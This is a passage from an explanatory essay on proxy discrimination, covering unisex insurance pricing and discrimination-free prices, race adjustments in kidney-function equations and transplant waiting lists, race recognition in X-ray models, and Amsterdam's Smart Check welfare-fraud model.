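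A persistent gap does not show that insurers evaded the ban. Men may drive more expensive cars, cover more miles or have worse claims records, and these averages do not compare men and women who are alike in those respects. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, explain that any remaining difference could arise because insurers charge reasonably for characteristics that happen to differ between men and women, or because those characteristics stand in for sex.

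There is less evidence on how insurers changed their formulas. In Actuarial Post's *‘Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*, the director of AA Insurance said the ban had led insurers to reassess age, occupation, postcode and car model. He called the directive "patently unfair" and gave no figures for the new weights. His account fits statistical theory, but it cannot show how much of the new weight came from sex.

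### Omitted-variable bias

If an input affects the outcome but is missing from a formula, the fitting procedure assigns part of its effect to whatever correlates with it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the expected yearly cost of a customer is

cost = a + b × x + c × g,

where x is 1 for builders and 0 for clerks, and g is 1 for men and 0 for women. If the insurer fits the formula without g, the surcharge for builders is no longer b. It becomes

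b + c × d,

where d is the share of men among builders minus the share of men among clerks.

In an invented example, insuring a man costs £200 a year and insuring a woman costs £100, so c is 100. Occupation itself has no effect on cost, so b is 0. Half the customers are builders and half are clerks. Men make up 80% of the builders and 20% of the clerks, so d is 0.6. A formula without sex therefore charges builders £60 more than clerks.

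The same result follows from a more general expression that does not require the effects to add up. An insurer that ignores the attribute charges

price(x) = Σ cost(x, g) × P(g given x),

where the sum runs over the groups g, and P(g given x) is the share of group g among customers with inputs x. For builders this gives 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = £180, and for clerks £120. The insurer has stopped asking about sex, but its price still contains a guess at the customer's sex based on her job.

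| | Expected cost | Price with sex deleted | Price using population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | £200 | £180 | £150 |
| Male clerk | £200 | £120 | £150 |
| Female builder | £100 | £180 | £150 |
| Female clerk | £100 | £120 | £150 |
| Average man | £200 | £168 | £150 |
| Average woman | £100 | £132 | £150 |

Removing sex from the inputs shrinks the gap between the average man's price and the average woman's from £100 to £36. The female builder now pays £80 more than she costs to insure, because most builders are men.

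The surviving share of the gap, 36%, is the square of the 0.6 correlation between occupation and sex. When cost depends only on sex, the share of the gap that survives with any set of inputs equals the share of the variation in sex that those inputs jointly explain. Many weak clues can together reveal a person's group almost perfectly, so a formula with hundreds of inputs could restore nearly the whole gap.

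### The discrimination-free price

Four actuarial researchers, Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich, proposed what they call a discrimination-free price, shown in the last column of the table. It replaces the share of each group among similar customers with its share of all customers:

price(x) = Σ cost(x, g) × P(g).

The insurer first fits a formula that includes sex. It then calculates two prices for each customer, one as if the customer were a woman and one as if the customer were a man, and averages them using the same weights for everybody. In the example, both builders and clerks pay 0.5 × £200 + 0.5 × £100 = £150. The weights do not depend on the customer's job, so the job can no longer serve as a clue to sex.

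*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) summarises an earlier procedure by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor (2011), who also fit a model with every input, including the protected attributes, but then set those attributes' coefficients to zero before making predictions. If the effects simply add up, as in the builder example, the resulting price differs from the discrimination-free price only by a constant. With c set to zero, everyone would pay £100, and the insurer would have to add £50 to each policy to cover its costs.

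*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) presents a related method for yes-or-no decisions such as admissions. The method trains a model with the protected attribute, then gives everyone the same value for that attribute, for instance by treating every applicant as a woman. Finally, it shifts all the scores by whatever constant makes the decisions most accurate. The paper sets two requirements for fairness. People whose other inputs are the same must receive the same result, and within each group the model must keep the ranking that the full model would give. Deleting sex can violate the second requirement. The full formula charges male builders and male clerks £200 each, but the formula without sex charges the builders £60 more.

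### What the adjustment needs and what it costs

All three methods need the attribute that they keep out of the final decision. European insurers are allowed to collect data on sex, but a US lender that is not allowed to ask applicants their race would have to estimate it.

The full model must also be accurate for each combination of group and inputs. If 99% of builders were men, the insurer would have few claims for estimating the cost of insuring a female builder, yet that estimate would make up half of every builder's price. Fagan cites two criticisms of this kind. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho showed that the Pope and Sydnor method often requires the protected attribute to be independent of the other inputs, and Talia Gillis argued that widespread correlations make the separated effects unstable. These criticisms matter because insurers need the method only when the inputs correlate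 with the attribute.

Ghili and colleagues prove their result on masking only for models in which the other inputs rank people in the same order whichever group they belong to. Some health risks do not meet this condition. The Commission notes that a family history of breast cancer affects a woman's risk differently from a man's, and allows insurers to consider sex when they assess it. A model that treated every applicant as a woman could rank a man with that history as a higher risk than another man whose actual risk was greater.

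Even a correct model can leave a gap between groups when an input has a real effect. Suppose a large car costs twice as much to insure as a small one, whoever drives it. Women cost £400 a year to insure in a small car and £800 in a large one, and men cost £600 and £1,200. There are as many women as men, but 80% of women drive small cars and 80% of men drive large ones.

| | Price using sex | Price with sex deleted | Price using population shares |
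|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | £400 or £600 | £440 | £500 |
| Large car | £800 or £1,200 | £1,120 | £1,000 |
| Average woman | £480 | £576 | £600 |
| Average man | £1,080 | £984 | £900 |
| All customers | £780 | £780 | £750 |

When the insurer deletes sex from its pricing inputs, a large car costs about 2.5 times as much to insure as a small one. The part of that ratio above 2 comes from the drivers' sex. The discrimination-free price brings the ratio back to 2, but men still pay £300 more on average, entirely because of the cars they drive. To reach demographic parity in premiums, the insurer would have to undercharge for large cars, overcharge for small ones, or go back to setting prices by sex.

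Another difficulty is that the population-share price in the last row brings in only £750 per customer, against an average cost of £780. This is because the price is calculated as if half the drivers of large cars were men, when 80% are. The insurer would have to raise every premium by 4% to break even.

Competition could also undermine the adjustment. By charging everyone £150, the insurer in the first example loses £30 on the average builder and gains £30 on the average clerk. A rival that only removed sex from its inputs could offer clerks £120, take their business and leave the first insurer with the builders. The adjusted price would be hard to sustain unless a regulator imposed it on every insurer. Ghili and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind, including their own, give up calibration, which is the weakness the rival would exploit.

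The adjustment also may not favour the group people expect it to protect. In the builder example, the average woman pays £100 when insurers use sex, £132 when they delete it and £150 when they also stop other inputs from acting as proxies for it. This result is acceptable to someone who objects to pricing by sex as such, but not to someone who wants to lower women's costs.

### When an input counts as a proxy

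The Commission's rule on risk factors "in their own right" assumes that someone can tell such factors from stand-ins for sex. Correlation is too broad a test, because most answers on an insurance form correlate at least slightly with sex. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use a stricter, logical definition, under which an input is a proxy if in some context it lets one infer the protected attribute. In their example from German credit data, no applicant for a car loan was a single woman, so any single applicant for one had to be a man. But such a pattern may be an accident in a small data set. Weerts and colleagues speak of proxy discrimination only if the model also uses what the input reveals.

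Another approach is to look at why an input predicts the outcome. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) discusses the view of the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz that an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. To test this, an analyst adds the attribute to the model and checks whether the input still predicts the outcome. Occupation in the builder example is a proxy by this test, because the £60 surcharge vanishes once the formula includes sex. Engine size is not, because large cars cost more for both sexes. Yet part of its weight in the formula without sex came from its correlation with sex. The test gives a yes-or-no answer, but the insurer's problem is one of degree. The discrimination-free price removes only the part of the weight that came from sex.

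Hellman applies the test to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a life insurer barred from using genetic information uses an algorithm that considers membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because of the disease, so the test correctly identifies it as a proxy. In the second, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses postcode, and it disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Postcode also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment after the analyst controlled for race. The test therefore doesn't classify postcode as a proxy, although many people consider it the standard example of one.

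The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson offers a historical account that does cover postcode. As Hellman describes it, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against their group. The feature need not correlate with the group today. In insurance, a trade that long shut women out could count as a proxy for sex even if its members really do have more accidents. The discrimination-free price would keep the surcharge for that trade, because it corrects for the trade's use as a stand-in for sex and not for how people came to have their jobs. Hellman objects that Johnson's account probably misses the Facebook case, because people with a genetic disease would seek one another's support even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

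The test in US constitutional law is instead intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court would have treated the preference as sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, as Hellman notes, machine learning would almost never use proxies, because a fitting procedure has no intentions.

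European law requires no such intention for direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment. Insurers also generally cannot justify direct discrimination, so it matters which inputs fall under it. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm directly discriminates if a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute significantly influences a person's worse treatment. Pregnancy has this link to sex. UK courts have required an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the criterion disadvantaged only men.

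The EU Court of Justice has sometimes accepted a looser connection. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could directly discriminate on grounds of religion, even though the ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues add that several inputs together can form such a link. For example, attendance at a boys' school that later admitted girls does not reveal a former pupil's sex, but attendance combined with age may.

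A higher price for customers who enter "Mr" on the form would almost certainly count as direct discrimination under this approach, because a customer would have a different title but for his sex. The comparison sites Confused.com and Quotezone told Which? (*Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*) that titles do not directly affect quotes. Part-time work, which Weerts and colleagues mention as a possible stand-in for sex in car insurance, is much less closely linked to sex, and an insurer could try to justify using it as a proportionate way to price risk. The tests give different results for shoe size. Many men and women wear the same size, so there is no exact correspondence, but if shoe size predicts accidents at all, it presumably does so because of sex.

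Fagan, writing about US law, would replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement called proxy power. An analyst records how much of the variation in loan repayment a model explains, then adds race and sees how much the figure rises. If it rises from 65% to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%. Fagan argues that a company choosing between two equally accurate models should use the one with less proxy power. Regulators could eventually set a cap, such as Fagan's example of 5%, and ignore differences below it because they may only reflect measurement error.

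However, this way of measuring proxy power gives better proxies lower scores. In the builder example, occupation explains 36% of the variation in expected cost, and adding sex raises this to 100%, so the proxy power is 64%. If every builder were a man and every clerk a woman, occupation would be a perfect proxy for sex, but its proxy power would be zero because adding sex would explain nothing more. The same problem arises in Fagan's own example of a bank that detects divorce from name changes and joint accounts. Fagan also describes multiplying an input's correlation with the attribute by its power to explain the outcome. That measure would rise as a proxy improved, and any workable cap would need something like it, though Fagan warns that it can be inaccurate.

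Hellman doubts that the meaning of the word "proxy" can settle which account is right, since people use it in all of these senses. She asks instead when the law should treat an input as if it were the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others. In her view, discrimination occurs when an attribute causes worse treatment, whatever anyone intended, and the law protects race and sex because distinctions based on them are especially likely to demean people. If a hiring model marks down graduates of a women's college, then, the college is a proxy for sex, because excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. She considers postcode a less clear case, but still a plausible proxy for race, because lending by neighbourhood has a well-known racial history.

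This explanation fits the insurance ban poorly. The men in *Test-Achats* paid more because women live longer on average, and it is hard to see how that price demeaned them. The Court relied instead on equal treatment of people in comparable situations. On that reasoning, an input stands in for sex to the extent that it makes a customer's price depend on the sex of other people who do the same job or drive the same car. The female builder's £180 price depends on the sex of other builders in this way.

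## Race in medical software: the kidney equation and X-ray models

For about two decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that raised the result by a fixed percentage if the patient was Black. The adjustment was a single visible number that anyone could delete, much as European insurers removed sex from their pricing. Software that detects disease in X-rays has no such number and does not take the patient's race as an input, but a similar program can be trained to recognise race from the image alone.

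### The 1.159 in the kidney formula

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that a person's kidneys filter each minute. Doctors state it in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size, and values that stay below 60 indicate chronic kidney disease. Doctors can measure GFR by injecting a tracer and timing how quickly the body clears it, but this is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. A high creatinine level suggests poor filtration, but it can also mean that the body makes a lot of creatinine. A muscular person with healthy kidneys may therefore have the same reading as a slight person with weaker ones.

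*A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2009) introduced a formula that became widely used. A research group called CKD-EPI, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, fitted it to data on 8,254 people with measured GFRs. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the formula is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

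For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68, the estimate is 18.0 without the last factor and 20.9 with it (18.0 × 1.159). The difference matters because US patients who are not yet on dialysis (treatment with a machine that filters the blood) generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant only once their estimate is 20 or lower. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. With this test result, a white man could start building up waiting time but a Black man could not. The Black man's estimate would reach 20 only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). If the unadjusted figure fell by two units a year in both men, the Black man would start about 16 months later.

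The 2009 paper treats age, sex and race as stand-ins for influences on creatinine other than filtration, mainly muscle mass. In its data, Black participants had higher measured GFRs on average than other people with the same creatinine level, age and sex, so the fitted formula included a multiplier for Black patients. A 1999 formula had used a larger multiplier, about 1.21. The kidney formula used race, a protected attribute, as a clue to muscle mass, which laboratories did not measure, whereas in the insurance example a permitted input, occupation, served as a clue to a protected attribute.

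*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea that Black people have more muscle a "non-evidence-based misconception". Hsu and colleagues found that creatinine levels were 8.7% higher in Black patients than in others, even after accounting for height, weight and fat-free mass. This partly supports the paper's criticism, because it means muscle cannot explain the whole difference, but it also suggests that the difference was real.

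Other objections apply even if the average difference is real. Race is a social category, and the formula reduced it to yes or no. A patient with one Black parent could get either of two estimates, one 16% higher than the other, depending on which box someone ticked. A multiplier fitted mostly to Americans may also be wrong for Black people elsewhere. In a discussion quoted by the laboratory newsletter CLN Stat, Chris Wunsch wrote that the American factor "represents a socioeconomic group, not race". Overestimating kidney function is also particularly harmful to a group with so much kidney disease. Black Americans are over three times as likely as white Americans to experience kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

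### Deletion, refitting and a second blood test

Some hospitals dropped the multiplier and kept the rest of the formula. In 2021, CKD-EPI compared this approach with several alternatives, using 4,050 people with measured GFRs, 579 of them Black. One was a new creatinine formula, which the group had fitted to the same data as the 2009 formula but without race. In the table, a plus sign means the formula typically overestimated GFR.

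| Formula | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients | Gap | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR, Black and other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 | 85.1% and 89.5% |
| Same formula, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4% and 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2% and 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, no race term (2012) | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 84.6% and 88.9% |
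| Creatinine and cystatin C, without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5% and 90.8% |

Deleting the multiplier turned an overestimate of 3.7 for Black patients into an underestimate of 7.1. Refitting the formula made estimates too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else, but the gap between the groups' errors stayed at 7.6. The refitted formula gives both men in the earlier example an estimate of 19.2, while the old one gave the Black man 20.9 and the white man 18.0.

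Refitting a formula without race could not have closed the gap between its average errors for Black patients and for other patients. Such a formula has to give the same estimate to everyone with the same creatinine level, age and sex. Among these people, the two groups' average errors therefore differ by the difference between their average measured GFRs, whatever the estimate is. When CKD-EPI varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data, each group's error changed but the gap stayed the same.

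But the old multiplier was too large. With it, Black patients' estimates were 3.2 units too high relative to other patients', and without it they were 7.6 units too low. By rough interpolation, a multiplier of about 1.11 would have closed the gap. Creatinine levels did differ in these data, but by less than the formula assumed, though the Philadelphia Inquirer traces the adjustment partly to a "false theory about differences in creatinine levels".

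The last column of the table supports a different conclusion. The refitted formula made errors of more than 30% almost equally often for the two groups, while the 2009 formula made them more often for Black patients. As with the bail score, the choice of measure affects which formula looks fair.

These data also provide little evidence about the patients for whom the transplant limit matters, since only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Results vary between studies too. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* compares six studies, in which some formulas overestimated Black patients' GFR and others underestimated it.

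Cystatin C is a protein that cells release at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys filter out. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does, so it is a more direct marker of filtration. The cystatin C formula had no race term, and its gap was only 0.8. In the algebra above, a better marker brings m₁ and m₂ closer together, which no choice of e can do. The formula that combined the two markers had a somewhat larger gap, because creatinine still affected the result, but it produced the fewest large errors among the race-free formulas.

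CLN Stat reports that Levey and colleagues tried replacing race with height and weight in the kidney equation, using data from more than 8,500 patients, and got more errors for African Americans.

Smoking, inflammation and thyroid disease can change cystatin C levels, and the test costs about £3.80 in England, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, studied 1,167 English adults with moderate kidney disease. Only 72.5% of estimates from cystatin C alone were within 30% of the measured filtration rate with the laboratory method they first used. Recalibrating the test raised this to 89.5%. Formulas that combined the two markers were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and worked equally well across age, sex and body-mass groups. But only 60 participants were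 Black, and Lamb and colleagues call for further research on which formula is most accurate for Black and South Asian people in England.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based formulas from its waiting-list decisions on 27 July 2022. The ban did not restore waiting time to people the old formula had already delayed. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, a second policy, in force since 5 January 2023, backdates their waiting time. A Black candidate qualifies if an old test estimated their kidney function at above 20 with the race adjustment but 20 or below without it. Hospitals had a year to search the records of the Black candidates on their lists. They needed to know candidates' race to find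 who qualified, even though the new formulas ignore it.

Laboratories had often printed two figures, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so a hospital could rely on the lower one when seeking waiting-time credit. The lower figure came from the formula with the race adjustment deleted, which underestimated Black patients' GFR in the 2021 comparison. Some of the credited time may therefore go beyond correcting the race-adjusted formula's error, though the evidence for patients with such low GFRs is limited. Supporters also defend the policy as restorative justice.

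Khazanchi and colleagues measured the policy's effects in a 2026 study of 181,314 transplant candidates. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.10 a month, but the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the relative gain persisted. By June 2025, 7,484 of the candidates who gained time had received a kidney.

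Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list could make others wait longer. If each extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone of another race, the rate for the other candidates should have fallen by roughly 5.3 × 56,344 ÷ 124,970, or 2.4 per 1,000 listings, given the sizes of the two groups. The estimated fall was 0.6, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7. (HCPLive prints the 0.6 without a minus sign, but the interval implies one.) L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, thinks the findings suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. The findings make a one-for-one loss unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

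The official monitoring figures are harder to interpret because the period after the 2022 ban also includes the waiting-time correction, so the effects of the two policies cannot be separated. According to the *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024), Black patients received 28.4% of kidney transplants in the two years before the ban and 30.2% in the two years after it. A Black candidate's chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance for Asian candidates, whom neither policy targeted, rose about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%.

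In its first year, the correction added waiting time to 32% of Black candidates' listings, and the share varied between transplant centres, according to research by Jesse Schold described in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026). Some candidates had lost no time to the formula, but others could not prove that they had. At one Chicago hospital, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the transplant system had identified as possibly eligible. Of these, 109 gained time, 104 had no qualifying laboratory result in the hospital's records, and nine had died before the hospital assessed them. Patients who saw doctors regularly are more likely to have an old blood test on file, so the correction can miss the people who had the worst access to care.

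### What the race-free formula may have cost

A low GFR estimate helps a patient qualify for a transplant, but it can also rule out a drug or reduce the dose. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a study by Casal and colleagues of 340 Black patients in early cancer-drug trials. When the race multiplier was removed, the number who would have been refused a drug or given an adjusted dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Up to 18% of patients would have received a different recommendation.

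That study tested removing the race coefficient without otherwise changing the equation. This underestimates Black patients' GFR by about twice as much as the 2021 formula does, so the study probably overstates the effect of the formula now in use. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that the 2021 formula made little difference to diabetes-drug dosing in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones.

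Patients of other races can lose a diagnosis because the 2021 formula tends to make their kidneys look healthier. CKD-EPI projected that switching to it would raise the number of Black adults in the United States classified as having chronic kidney disease from 4.6 million to 5.2 million, and lower the number of other adults from 25.2 million to 22.0 million. In *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of the patients studied no longer met the criteria for the disease under the new formula. Some of them may never have had it, but a formula that overestimates their GFR will also miss some who do.

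No adjustment to a creatinine formula is safe for every purpose, because an error that hastens one treatment may delay another. Measuring cystatin C partly resolves this conflict by reducing the error.

### Recognising race in an X-ray

An X-ray model is usually a neural network, a program that converts pixel brightnesses into a long list of numbers, called features, and combines these into a probability of disease. Race is not an input, and radiologists do not normally expect to see it in a chest X-ray.

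In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021; final version Gichoya et al., 2022) trained such networks to predict each patient's recorded race. They measured how often the networks could tell apart two randomly chosen patients, one of a given race and one not. Guessing would succeed half the time. The networks succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, 87% to 96% on chest CT scans, and 81% on mammograms.

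The researchers found no simple explanation for the networks' ability to identify race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone had a success rate of only 55%, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses had a rate of 61%. The researchers then degraded the images by adding noise, lowering the resolution, and filtering out the fine detail or the broad shapes. Heavy damage reduced accuracy, but the networks could still identify race in some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to a person. They could also identify race from separate parts of the image.

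A hospital therefore has no single feature it can delete to remove race from an X-ray. Information about race seems to be spread across the image, much like the 101 weak clues that together reveal a loan applicant's group, and removing all of it could also remove the signs of disease.

### Encoding race and using it

The fact that one network can learn to recognise race does not prove that another, trained to find pneumonia, relies on race. Researchers have tried to check for this reliance by keeping a trained disease model's features fixed and training a new final step to predict race from them. Ben Glocker and colleagues, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), found that this test cannot establish whether the model uses race in its diagnoses.

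A small invented model shows why. Suppose it produces two features, u for cloudiness in the lungs and v for some texture that differs between races. Its pneumonia score is

2 × u + 0 × v.

The new final step could predict race from v with perfect accuracy, but changing v would not change any diagnosis, so the model encodes race without using it. If the second weight were 0.5, the model would also be using race. The distinction between encoding and using also matters when people try to remove race or sex from the internal features of language models that screen résumés.

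Glocker and colleagues used two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to train networks that predict disease, race and sex together. They then examined whether the features that separated sick patients from healthy ones also separated patients by race and sex. Disease models had different true and false positive rates across groups, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test images to make the groups more alike in make-up and disease rates.

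Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases in patients under 60 and 70% in older patients, whatever their race. If half of the Black patients with pneumonia are under 60 but only a fifth of the white patients are, the model detects 80% of the Black patients' cases and 74% of the white patients'. Matching the groups by age removes the gap, so race played no part in it. When a gap remains after matching, as some did in the real data, the model may be using race, the labels may be wrong more often for one group, or the groups may differ in ways that the researchers did not match.

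Using race does not by itself make a model's errors unfair. The 2009 kidney formula used race as an input, and its median errors differed less between racial groups than those of the version with race removed. Evidence that an X-ray model uses race is a reason to compare its errors across racial groups. To do that, the hospital needs to keep race in its records, even if the model never receives it.

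### Corrected models at new hospitals

Engineers can also correct an image model during training, for instance by giving more weight to the group it serves worst or by penalising features that reveal group membership. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested such corrections on six collections of chest X-rays, and on images of skin and eyes, in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, final version 2024). The corrections reduced the gaps in error rates with little loss of accuracy on new patients from the same source as the training data.

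The benefit often did not carry over to other hospitals. A model with a small gap where it was trained could have a large one elsewhere. Models whose features revealed less about patients' demographics tended to have smaller gaps in the new settings, so Yang and colleagues suggest considering this when choosing a model. This is a pattern across many models, so removing demographic information from a particular one may not help.

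A correction fitted to one hospital's circumstances can fail at another. Suppose a model misses more pneumonia in Black patients at one hospital because most of their images come from an old scanner. Engineers close the gap by training the model to give higher scores to images with features typical of Black patients. At a hospital where all patients are scanned on the same new machine, there was no gap to close, so the higher scores cause extra false alarms for Black patients.

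*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports gains that extended to other hospitals. The researchers built a program that generates artificial chest X-rays for a specified disease, age, sex and race, and used it to make more than 565,000 images balanced across groups. They trained diagnostic models first on these images and then on real ones. On X-rays from five institutions, the models became more accurate, and the gap between groups in missed diagnoses shrank by 19.3%. Most of the gap remained, and artificial images can only reflect what the generator learned from real records.

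Those records are a weak point in much of this research. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, software extracts the disease labels from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, more of that group's sick patients are labeled healthy, much as the hospital's cost label hid Black patients' need for care. Balancing the images or removing race from the features would not correct that error. The nearest equivalent to cystatin C would be an independent test for the disease, such as a CT scan, given to a sample of patients from every group regardless of what radiologists saw on the X-ray.

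## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: correcting the training data

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. An early test showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, so the city's data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. This closed the gap on the applications they tested. In a live pilot with new applicants, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, and the city ended the project.

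### How the city built Smart Check

Dutch officials had reason to be careful because an earlier national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review investigation, describes Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer system for detecting welfare fraud.

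In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model was meant to take over this screening and send fewer people to investigators, who would find errors in a larger share of cases.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age. They also left out postcode because it can reveal ethnicity. They dropped some variables after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the city to stop the project, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site.

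The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs. This makes it possible to see how much an applicant's assets raised her score, but not whether assets partly act as a proxy for nationality.

The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, which staff had marked as worthwhile or not, a judgment the city admitted was subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

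Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Caseworkers deciding on their own, by contrast, wrongly investigated women and Dutch people more often.

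### Which group the first model treated worse

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published the first model's error rates by nationality. One of its measures, the false positive share, is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group, including those who deserved investigation.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
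| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the first three measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse. By the false discovery rate, Dutch applicants did.

Dividing each group's false positive share in the table by its false positive rate gives the proportion of the group that was not worth investigating: 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 43.88) and 53% of Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 25.86). The base rates, the proportions that were worth investigating, are therefore about 60% and 47%. Because they differ, the fairness criteria conflict here as they did for the bail score.

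Lighthouse Reports does not say which data set these figures describe. They most likely describe the past investigations used for training and testing, because base rates of 60% and 47% fit those investigations and are far too high for ordinary applicants. The base rates are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Amsterdam's welfare applicants make errors. One piece of evidence points the other way, since the ratio of the false positive shares, 1.29, matches the 30% gap reported for the 2021–22 applications.

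### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that could miss the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share was also easier to calculate. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a general guide for the city's developers, notes that it requires no information about people the model did not flag, apart from their number. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong, and it does not normally investigate them.

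However, an equal false positive share does not protect innocent people equally, because the share is calculated over the whole group, including people the city would be right to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, since only 40% of the non-Dutch group were not worth investigating. Innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants.

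The handbook also includes a question for developers about whether they trust their labels, and suggests that they usually can. It was doubtful that Smart Check's labels could be trusted, and every measure in the table except the share flagged depends on them.

### How reweighting works

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts when the fitting procedure looks for the best formula. The inputs and labels stay the same. A standard rule from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders gives each case the weight

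P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Combinations that are more common than expected count for less, and rarer ones count for more.

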